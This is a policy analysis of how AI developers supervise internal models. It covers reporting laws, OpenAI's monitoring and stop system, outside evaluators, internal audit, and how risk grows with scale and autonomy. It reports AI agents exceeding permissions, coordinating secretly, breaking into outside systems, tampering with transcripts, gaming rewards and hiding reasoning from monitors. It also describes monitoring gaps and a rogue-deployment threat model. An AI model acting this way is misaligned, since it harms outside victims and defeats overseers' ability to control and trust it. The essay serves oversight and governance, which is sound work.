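Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does. A company would have to file a report when it relied on a model for important work, gave it access to sensitive infrastructure or ran it with reduced safeguards, whatever it called the project. These criteria match the risk well but rely on companies to describe their own use honestly. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it would cover some harmless projects and miss some dangerous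 ones.

They also discuss inspections and continuous logs of changes to a model. American nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. To enforce its rules, a state could scale fines to revenue, block a company's public releases until its internal use complies, or hold executives personally liable for knowingly misdescribing internal systems. Blocking releases would hurt a developer much more than a $1 million fine, but someone would first have to detect the violation.

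*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a single risk report that would satisfy existing laws in California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It would have to argue that the model was safe to use, which would be a clear improvement on summarising whatever assessments happen to exist. The report would include signs of insider threats, which the company would mainly send to regulators in confidence. To keep the work manageable, the report could usually cover just the most capable or most dangerous internal model, so the twenty-user research model might not appear in it, depending on what else the company was running.

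Charnock and colleagues group what such reports should contain into four categories: what the internal models can do (capabilities), what the company does with them (usage), how it keeps them under control (safety mitigations), and how it makes decisions about them and handles problems (governance). For each category, they weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks. Developers could use the same framework for public documents, such as system cards, and for private reports to regulators.

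The governance category is the most relevant to the failures at OpenAI, where employees knew about the agents' behaviour but the leaders of incident response did not. A regulator who asked which channels staff use to report incidents, as Charnock and colleagues propose, might have found that weakness without knowing anything about the model.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called for a legal duty to publish records, not just summaries, of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web. Such records would have let Hugging Face check OpenAI's account of the break-in for itself. Publishing them could also help other attackers learn how the break-in worked, so sharing them with independent reviewers would be safer.

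### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit what they disclose. A competitor who saw a list of a developer's internal models, with their capabilities and uses, would learn which research was succeeding. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting this information, and that it could leak through public-records laws or a break-in at the regulator.

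To address the first of these dangers, the state laws exempt internal-use reports from public-records requests and restrict which officials may read them. They also let a developer redact trade secrets from published documents if it describes what it removed and why. In Illinois, a developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict their note-taking.

Theft from the regulator is harder to rule out. An agency that held detailed descriptions of every developer's unreleased models would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and a state emergency office is unlikely to have an AI developer's security budget. This is a strong argument against sending model weights or full test results to several state agencies, but a weaker one against sending a list of each model's name, owner and rough capability level, which would be far less useful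 to a thief. Inspectors could also read the most sensitive records at the company without taking copies.

The burden of a reporting law depends on what it requires. Continuous monitoring by outsiders would be expensive, and both regulators and auditors would need technical experts whom AI companies are also trying to hire. Rules meant for a company's main internal models could also slow down small experiments that pose little danger. Building a first inventory would take substantial work, but OpenAI needed one after the breach whether or not a regulator had asked for it.

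## Company rules and internal audit after the 2026 breaches

The state laws leave most decisions about supervising internal models to the companies that build them. Since August 2026, OpenAI has rewritten its research rules because its agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic paused some of its work after its models broke into outside companies. Both have promised to let outside experts work inside the company. Researchers have also proposed an internal audit unit that would examine a company's controls and report to the board rather than to the managers it checks.

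### From an alert to a pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks). For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. These rules would have covered the unmonitored tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

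OpenAI monitors the model in stages. Small detectors check its internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which search the model's actions and reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

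If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI then expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time, but under OpenAI's wording staff make the decision and might still let a run continue.

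Even so, the new rule is an improvement, because it favours stopping when there is doubt. Under it, the responders on 27 June could not have let the scanning continue just because it came from an approved test, since the alert was not false. On 19 July, the first shutdowns came more than five and a half hours after the decisive alert. A 30-minute limit would have led to a pause about five hours earlier, if staff could have identified the right runs that quickly.

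Paging three teams also helps with incidents that involve both security and alignment, such as the July outage, because researchers and safety staff now get the same alert as security staff. But the August post does not make any one person or team responsible for such an incident. This matters little in the first half hour, but afterwards someone has to decide when to restart, find out why the model misbehaved and warn any outside victim.

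One workable arrangement would put the head of incident response in charge of the incident and an alignment researcher in charge of explaining the model's behaviour. Both would have to approve restarting tests, to avoid a repeat of 7 July, when tests resumed before anyone had addressed the agents' behaviour.

### Control Room and the register of research jobs

Staff can pause a job only if they can find it and have a reliable way to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a 9 November post, describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model's output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. The job sends that number with each request for output to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks whether the job still has permission.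 Once someone orders a stop, the engine refuses the job's further requests.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system temporarily stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI put the control in the engine because researchers constantly change their own code, so that code is a poor place for a safety mechanism. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests.

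The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. Under the August rules, a serious alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and another 30 to assess, so monitoring and human review account for nearly all of the possible delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of a job may keep running after the model's output stops. A program the model had already launched might therefore keep running until someone shut it down separately.

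OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its statement of 18 November, covers the period from training to public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, OpenAI no longer waits for a human decision, and the job stops automatically.

A model is less isolated once it is deployed internally. Employees may then give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring. Looser isolation is hard to avoid if the model is to do useful work, but it makes a monitoring failure more serious than it would be in a sealed training run.

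Control Room also gives OpenAI something close to an inventory of its research jobs. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still writing a framework for them. Six weeks later, OpenAI required them for running an agent. That is fast progress, but depending on who approves it, an approved case could be anything from a brief form to a rigorous argument.

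There is some evidence that the monitoring works. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, reports that OpenAI credits its monitor with catching this. The isolation had failed again, but this time the company found out from its own monitoring rather than from a victim's public disclosure. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

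### Anthropic's pauses and the promised evaluators

The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic argued it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, citing its 186-page risk report. But in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) also reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents. A partial pause is compatible with Anthropic's earlier argument, but it suggests that the company found more to repair than that argument implied.

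Anthropic's promised outside evaluators are called embedded evaluators because they will work within the company, with employee-level access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not settled standards for the evaluators' access, reporting or funding. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged to give evaluators employee-level access.

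OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

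In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI newsletter thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each evaluator what its study needs, which may include source code, training data and unreleased models. The criticism is still fair, because an evaluator with access only to the materials for an agreed question is less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody has asked about, as the internal team did when it saw agents using a message board in May.

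Apollo has published its terms, as thezvi reports. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are reasonable for a technical study but more restrictive for an inquiry into who ignored a warning, where conversations with staff may be the main evidence.

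Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House accord of 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. OpenAI describes its new assessments as part of its commitments under the accord.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | What outsiders can check |
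|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wider monitoring and pause rules | Operating since August | The published rules, but not how often staff follow them |
| Control Room | Operating across OpenAI's research | Its published design, but no independent test results |
| OpenAI's outside assessments | Agreements signed in November | Apollo's terms now, and reports later |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | First evaluator named, with standards unsettled in October | The business relationship with Accenture |
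| External auditor and board committee under the accord | Promised | Whether each company names them and publishes results |

CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Publishing those numbers would reveal little of value to a competitor and would help outsiders tell whether staff use the system regularly or hesitate to use it.

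California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. That number is an allegation. The lawsuit may reveal more, because the state may be able to obtain internal records that OpenAI's voluntary assessors would need permission to publish.

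### How an internal audit unit would work

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could adopt internal audit, a standard practice at listed companies, banks and public bodies. Internal auditors test whether controls run by others in the company work, and they report directly to the board. A head of research can dispute a finding but should not be able to suppress it.

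A chief audit executive leads the internal audit unit and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. The plan puts the company's largest risks first, so a unit that knew about the 2026 breaches would probably audit research clusters and outside testing contractors before lower-risk areas such as travel expenses. The auditors need access to policies, incident records, staff, logs and sometimes the models themselves, and in principle this access is unrestricted.

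Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. A model audit might test whether a filter blocks dangerous requests. This is the most direct kind, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay releases and soon goes out of date as models and attacks change. A system audit looks at access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response, which change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed. A governance audit examines who makes decisions, who can override them and how problems are reported to senior management. It is the cheapest kind and stays valid the longest.

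Given what went wrong in 2026, a developer should start by auditing its systems and governance. An auditor could have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and reporting, or Anthropic's unchecked test network, without knowing how to train a model. Gomez and colleagues, writing before the breaches, list Irregular's security tests among the outside checks that developers already use, but those tests later turned out to need checking too.

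The company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in doing both, with an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists and controls which of them can see the most sensitive material. Audits can run once a year, every few months or continuously. An annual cycle seems too slow for research jobs that start and finish within a week, though it may be enough for reviewing the board's own procedures.

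Judging by the evidence Gomez and colleagues present, no frontier developer has tested the proposal. They found little sign in 2025 that outside assurance covered company-wide governance. They also cite Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. A board can help preserve it by making its own decisions about appointing and dismissing the chief audit executive, but it can't help much if its members always defer to the founder.

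### An unregistered model, from discovery to the board

OpenAI already checks continually for models that run outside Control Room, according to The Insider. An audit unit that wants to know whether its company's register of research jobs is complete would test whether this kind of check works, using records that the researchers do not control.

The auditors ask the administrators of one computing cluster for ten days of usage data. The processors ran for 1,000,000 hours in total, but the registered jobs account for only 984,640. The missing 15,360 hours equal 64 processors running continuously for ten days. The explanation could be innocent, such as maintenance, so the auditors ask the administrators to find the machines.

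The machines turn out to be running an old copy of a research model with access to tools. A researcher started it four months earlier, before the register existed, using a private copy of the inference software. That software doesn't check the register for permission, so the central stop button has no effect on it.

The auditors call the head of incident response within the hour. They don't shut the model down themselves, because they would be running a control they may later have to assess. The security, safety and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the model is harmless, so the administrators disconnect the machines from the network and stop the model, but keep its files and logs.

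Over the next two weeks, the auditors find out who knew about the model. The researcher wanted to finish an experiment, and their manager assumed registration applied only to new jobs. Security leadership had never heard of the model. Its transcripts show that it wrote and ran code but did not leave its assigned machines.

Although nothing bad happened, the auditors have a serious finding, because a model with tools ran for four months without monitoring or a working stop button. They repeat the usage comparison on every other cluster in case there are more unmonitored models. They also ask the safety team to test the old copy, which lacks any safety training the company has added since.

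The chief audit executive sends a draft report to the heads of research and security. They can correct factual errors and must reply in writing, but the report does not need their approval. In their reply, they promise that within 30 days the clusters will reject any job without a registration number, and they name the person responsible for the change.

The report then goes to the board's audit or safety committee with the reply attached. If the chief executive had approved the unregistered model, the chief audit executive would take the matter straight to the committee's chair. The committee can ask for a faster repair, bring in an outside specialist or ask the company's lawyers whether a regulator needs to know. Three months later, the auditors start a harmless unregistered job without warning the administrators. If it runs, the repair has failed, and the auditors can measure how long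 it takes anyone to notice.

### The costs of closer supervision

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, though this varies widely between jobs. If the monitored work used 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for OpenAI. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

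OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays may be a greater burden than the computing expense, because a competitor with weaker rules could use that time to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that progress may need to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had by then signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

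This is a good argument for applying the same rules to every developer, but a weaker one against monitoring. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks in August and again for 11 days in September. If better monitoring prevents even one such stop, it may save research time overall. A long pause while competitors continue is much harder for a company to justify to investors than steady spending on monitoring.

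Closer supervision also exposes secrets to more people. Gomez and colleagues accept that auditors with technical access can do better work but may also leak information. They suggest tiered access, secure rooms and time limits. An auditor checking the register of jobs needs usage records and names, not the model's weights. Someone testing the model needs more access, but a team of six, as in Apollo's case, is small enough to vet carefully and to log everything it does. The added risk seems acceptable for most projects, given how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures went unnoticed without such people.

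Too many alerts could undo much of the benefit. Suppose a company gets ten high-priority alerts a day and one a month is real. Staff would see about 300 alerts for each real one, and three teams could spend up to a combined 15 hours a day on them. Staff would soon learn to expect false alarms. OpenAI's rule would also put them under pressure to find an innocent explanation within 30 minutes, because otherwise a colleague's experiment stops. Internal auditors could check a sample of dismissed alerts each month to see whether staff had good reasons for dismissing them.

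Fewer alerts may also mean that a model has become better at hiding its intent. The Next Web quotes earlier OpenAI research which found that monitoring a model's written reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent". The risk is greatest when a developer trains the model to avoid what the monitor flags. OpenAI's detectors also monitor the model's internal activity, which should make hiding harder, but the company has not published enough for outsiders to judge by how much.

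Payment is a more serious problem when an evaluator has other business with the company it assesses. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could lose that business as well as the evaluation contract if it published a damaging report. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably also struggle to qualify as an auditor under Illinois's rule on financial interests.

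Refusing payment removes one source of pressure but does not give the evaluator control. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Anthropic is discussing pilot projects with non-profits that would use their own funds. Internal auditors cannot replace outside evaluators because they depend on the company for their whole salary, but they can stay after a four-month project ends and check whether managers made the repairs they promised.

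### Staff concerns about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about models the companies had not released. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main concerns: reinforcement learning can teach a model to get around restrictions to earn its reward, and some of the most advanced internal models reportedly conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

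Some staff thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The Greek newspaper Τα Νέα's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) reports that the companies were considering keeping their strongest models for internal use only, giving selected users limited access, or halting further training.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

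The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than their colleagues are. Their account is still believable, because both companies have published examples of internal models exceeding their instructions. Altman had also said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web. The report can't establish how common the problem is or how many employees want training to stop.

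Anthropic's reply is right about internal use. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but the model may still have access to the company's code, staff and computing power. If companies keep their strongest models in-house for longer, their own monitoring and the few outsiders given access will have to catch problems that the public might otherwise have found.

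Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An internal audit unit could have investigated the warning that OpenAI's executives reportedly received before the Hugging Face breach, and taken its findings to the board without the executives' approval. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

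## How the risk changes with scale and autonomy

Close supervision takes money and time, so a company has to decide which internal systems need the most of it. The obvious candidates are systems that operate at large scale (many copies, runs, users or machines) and systems with high autonomy, which work for long periods without a human decision. The known cases vary widely in both scale and autonomy.

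| Case | Operators | Who did not know | Scale | Autonomy | Detection time | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's email scanner, 2015 | Email engineers, number unknown | The security team and its chief | All incoming mail | None | Weeks | Loss of privacy and a reported security flaw, with no known theft |
| San Francisco's network, 2007–08 | One | Senior managers | Most of the city government | None | At least 13 months for senior managers | 12 days without administrative access, and about $866,000 |
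| Clinton's email server, 2009–13 | Two for most of the period | State Department security staff | One server | None | No security review in her four years in office | Classified information on private servers, with a break-in neither confirmed nor ruled out |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | One | xAI's reviewers, apparently | A public chatbot | Low | Hours, by users | Dozens of posts about a conspiracy theory |
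| OpenAI's paused model, 2026 | A limited group of staff | Nobody, as far as is known | Few users | High | Apparently short | Results posted in public against instructions |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, 2026 | A small number of staff | Leaders of incident response | About 1,200 linked agents | High | 9 days from the break-in | Stolen credentials and four private code repositories |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Anthropic and a contractor | Both, about the open network | 141,006 runs in the first review | High | About three months to more than six | Four incidents, with live data read, records deleted and malware on 15 systems |

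Meta has published too little about its own test to compare it with these.

### What the comparison cannot show

The seven cases do not establish whether autonomy makes the harm worse. The two with confirmed break-ins at other organisations both involved autonomous agents, but those agents were also taking tests of hacking ability, without their usual safeguards, on networks that staff wrongly believed were sealed. Any of these conditions could explain the harm. Because the seven cases differ in at least six respects, almost any pattern among them could be a coincidence.

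The cases are also a biased sample because each became public only after somebody noticed it. They leave out any covert systems that were never found, which would have the longest detection times.

These measurements are rough. Scale refers to customers' mail in the Yahoo case and to test runs in the Anthropic case. Detection time depends on which event it is counted from. OpenAI dates the first stray file its agents left on the shared package service to 20 April, 90 days before the decisive alert, but that file did no known harm. A city's consulting bill and classified emails on a private server have no common unit of measurement.

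Comparisons within one company are more useful, because fewer things change at once. The records from Anthropic and OpenAI allow a few.

### More runs, more incidents

The simplest effect of scale is arithmetic:

expected incidents = number of runs × chance per run

Suppose one run in 50,000 leads to an incident. A team that does 100 runs should expect 0.002 incidents, so 500 such teams would have about one between them. A company that does 141,006 runs should expect about 2.8. If the runs are independent, the small team has a 0.2% chance of at least one incident and the company has a 94% chance.

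The rate is illustrative, but it is close to the rate in Anthropic's first review, which identified three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000.

The formula assumes that every run carries the same chance of an incident, which was not true at Anthropic. Four of the six runs behind those incidents shared the same badly named target. The rate also depends heavily on which runs a company counts. In Anthropic's wider search, the rate was four in about 481 million, or one in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the first rate. This is presumably because most of the added transcripts came from work where the model had little opportunity to break into anything. A company should therefore estimate the chance separately for each kind of work, because an average across mostly harmless runs would understate the risk of the others.

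The calculation also assumes that all incidents are equally harmful and that nobody stops the runs after the first one. A company that detects its first incident and seals the network may avoid the other two.

Small operations can't measure their own incident rate. If 100 runs pass without an incident, the team can be 95% confident only that the chance of an incident per run is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 50,000, the team would need about 150,000 runs without an incident, and someone would have to check each one properly. A good record over a few hundred runs is therefore weak evidence of safety.

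Lowering the chance of an incident per run can offset the effect of scale. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that its production instructions and software can reduce that chance a hundredfold. This would lower the company's expected incidents from 2.8 to 0.028, the same as for 1,410 unprotected runs.

### When agents can communicate

Expected counts can be summed across runs even when the runs affect one another, provided the probability used for each run is correct. But a rate measured on isolated agents may be badly wrong for agents that can communicate, and the 94% figure holds only for independent runs.

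OpenAI's agents were far from independent of one another. Wijk and colleagues found 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

In a simple model, 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting an attack. If they are isolated, the expected number of attackers is 0.024. If they share a message board and nine in ten will join any attack that begins, the chance that one begins is still about 2.4%, but about 1,080 agents then take part, so the expected number of attackers is about 26. Doubling the number of linked agents doubles both the chance that an attack begins and its size, so the expected number of attackers quadruples.

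Real agents may do worse than this, because communication can also make an attack easier to start. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tests to run experiments for the others. The investigators believe the group reached several results that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone, though they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

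The large majority of agents never found the board, so it may have been reasonable to assume that they were independent. Keeping agents apart therefore makes a large system less dangerous without reducing how much work it does, as long as someone checks that they stay apart.

### How a system goes beyond its operator's intention

Yahoo's scanner searched an enormous amount of mail but could not expand its own search. An agent chooses its own steps toward a goal. When a step fails, it tries another, and once it runs out of permitted steps, it may try one its operator would have forbidden. A person who checks in every few minutes can refuse that step, but an agent working through the night may take it hours before anyone looks.

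An agent may try to bypass restrictions even when its task is not dangerous. On 8 May, OpenAI had an agent in training fill in a spreadsheet that depended on online documents. The agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After searching for a long time for a solution, the agent tried and failed to break through the restriction. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded for it.

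Risk also grows with the length of a run. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unauthorized, the chance of at least one unauthorized action is 0.1% in a run of ten actions and about 39% in a run of 5,000. The longer run has as many opportunities for an unauthorized action as 500 of the shorter ones, and its later actions may well be riskier because the agent has already tried the permitted options.

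OpenAI's data support this. During the tests that led to the breach, the company varied its agents' reasoning effort, meaning how much they could write while working through a problem. Agents set to higher effort were more likely to take part in the unauthorised message board. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies because OpenAI set the effort itself. But agents that worked longer also had more time to come across the board, so they weren't necessarily more willing to join it.

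Task difficulty also mattered. The 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, since an agent with a solvable task can finish early, while an agent with an impossible one keeps going until something stops it. Either way, a developer could remove some of the pressure by removing broken tasks and rewarding agents for reporting that they cannot finish.

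The behaviour also became more severe during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant. The more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply, which a company that only counted violations would have missed.

### Why few users no longer means little harm

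An ordinary internal tool acts only when someone uses it, so having few users usually limits the damage. This protection fails when one user can start thousands of agents, or when one agent can work for days. Few people at OpenAI used the main model involved in the breach. Transformer points out that neither of the failures OpenAI reported in July involved AI that the public could use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

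The paused model is the closest example of what autonomy can do without scale. It was working for one user when it posted its results publicly, and the harm was slight. The agents at Hugging Face were numerous as well as persistent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. This is plausible because a model used inside the company can reach the code and computing power that produce its successors, which a model used by customers mostly cannot.

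### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, one that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

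METR based its assessment on what the agents could do, what they tended to do and how well the companies monitored them. Agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. On that evidence, a rogue deployment was more likely to arise from an ordinary task than from a plan to take over.

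The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, though its quality varied. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company could disable or fool them with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. Because models do hard work by reasoning in writing, METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very difficult for the models of the time.

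The Hugging Face breach fits this assessment fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so it was not quite a rogue deployment, but nobody had authorized their joint activity. The company found the connection within about a day once it investigated seriously. However, METR's reassurance depends on an active investigation, and OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, so the agents faced no such investigation for another week.

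METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. There was some sign of this on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping every agent is therefore not enough if their files remain, because later agents can use them to continue a harmful effort. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

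METR does not appear to have repeated the four-company study. Later assessments are narrower:

- In August Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The rating covers an unreleased internal model as well as Mythos 5.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that rating for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, appears to refer to this review when it describes METR as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.
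- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had much better access. It agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR, an outside AI safety group, has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that agents could in principle have escaped it, and that only about 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. At that rate, between 6,000 and 25,000 of every 100,000 equally active sessions would have gone unmonitored. The figures describe the system on or before 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring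 system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Anthropic has had gaps too. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's August report has a section on unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

None of these later assessments updates METR's spring conclusion about hiding a large deployment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's conclusion is best read as a minimum estimate of what agents can do now.

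### When a larger system is easier to catch

Larger systems are not always riskier, because their problems can be easier to detect. Heavy traffic exposed OpenAI's agents in the July outage, and fewer agents might have kept their administrator account for longer. The May change to Grok became known within hours because the bot answered so many people in public. By contrast, Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year and a half before the company detected an upload, and Anthropic took more than six months to find the January break-in by a single model.

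Misconduct is easier to detect when there is more of it, and harder to detect when there is more innocent activity around it. If a company's software carefully reviews a random 1% of transcripts, it has a 99.9% chance of reading at least one from an attack involving 700 agents. If only six of 141,006 runs contain a break-in, the chance of reading at least one of those six is about 6%. Even modest sampling would probably have exposed the attack on Hugging Face, while finding Anthropic's incidents called for a targeted search or a check of the network.

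A large incident is also harder to understand after it is found. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, mostly on AI agents that analysed the records. Their software missed several cases of transcript tampering, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI reviewers were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them.

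Volume therefore helps only if someone understands what it means, as OpenAI's responders did not after the July outage.

### What a small system can do without

A research group might run a text-only model that summarises papers for five colleagues and has no tools or network connection. Full supervision would be disproportionate, because the model takes no actions for a live monitor to block and does nothing that an on-call team would need to stop within half an hour. The group could also skip outside evaluators and the long safety case that a major training run calls for.

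The best controls to drop are those with a high fixed cost. A round-the-clock team costs about the same whether it watches one small model or a whole cluster. Most of the computing cost of automated monitoring, however, shrinks with the system, so saving money will be a poor reason to leave the monitor off if the group later gives its model tools.

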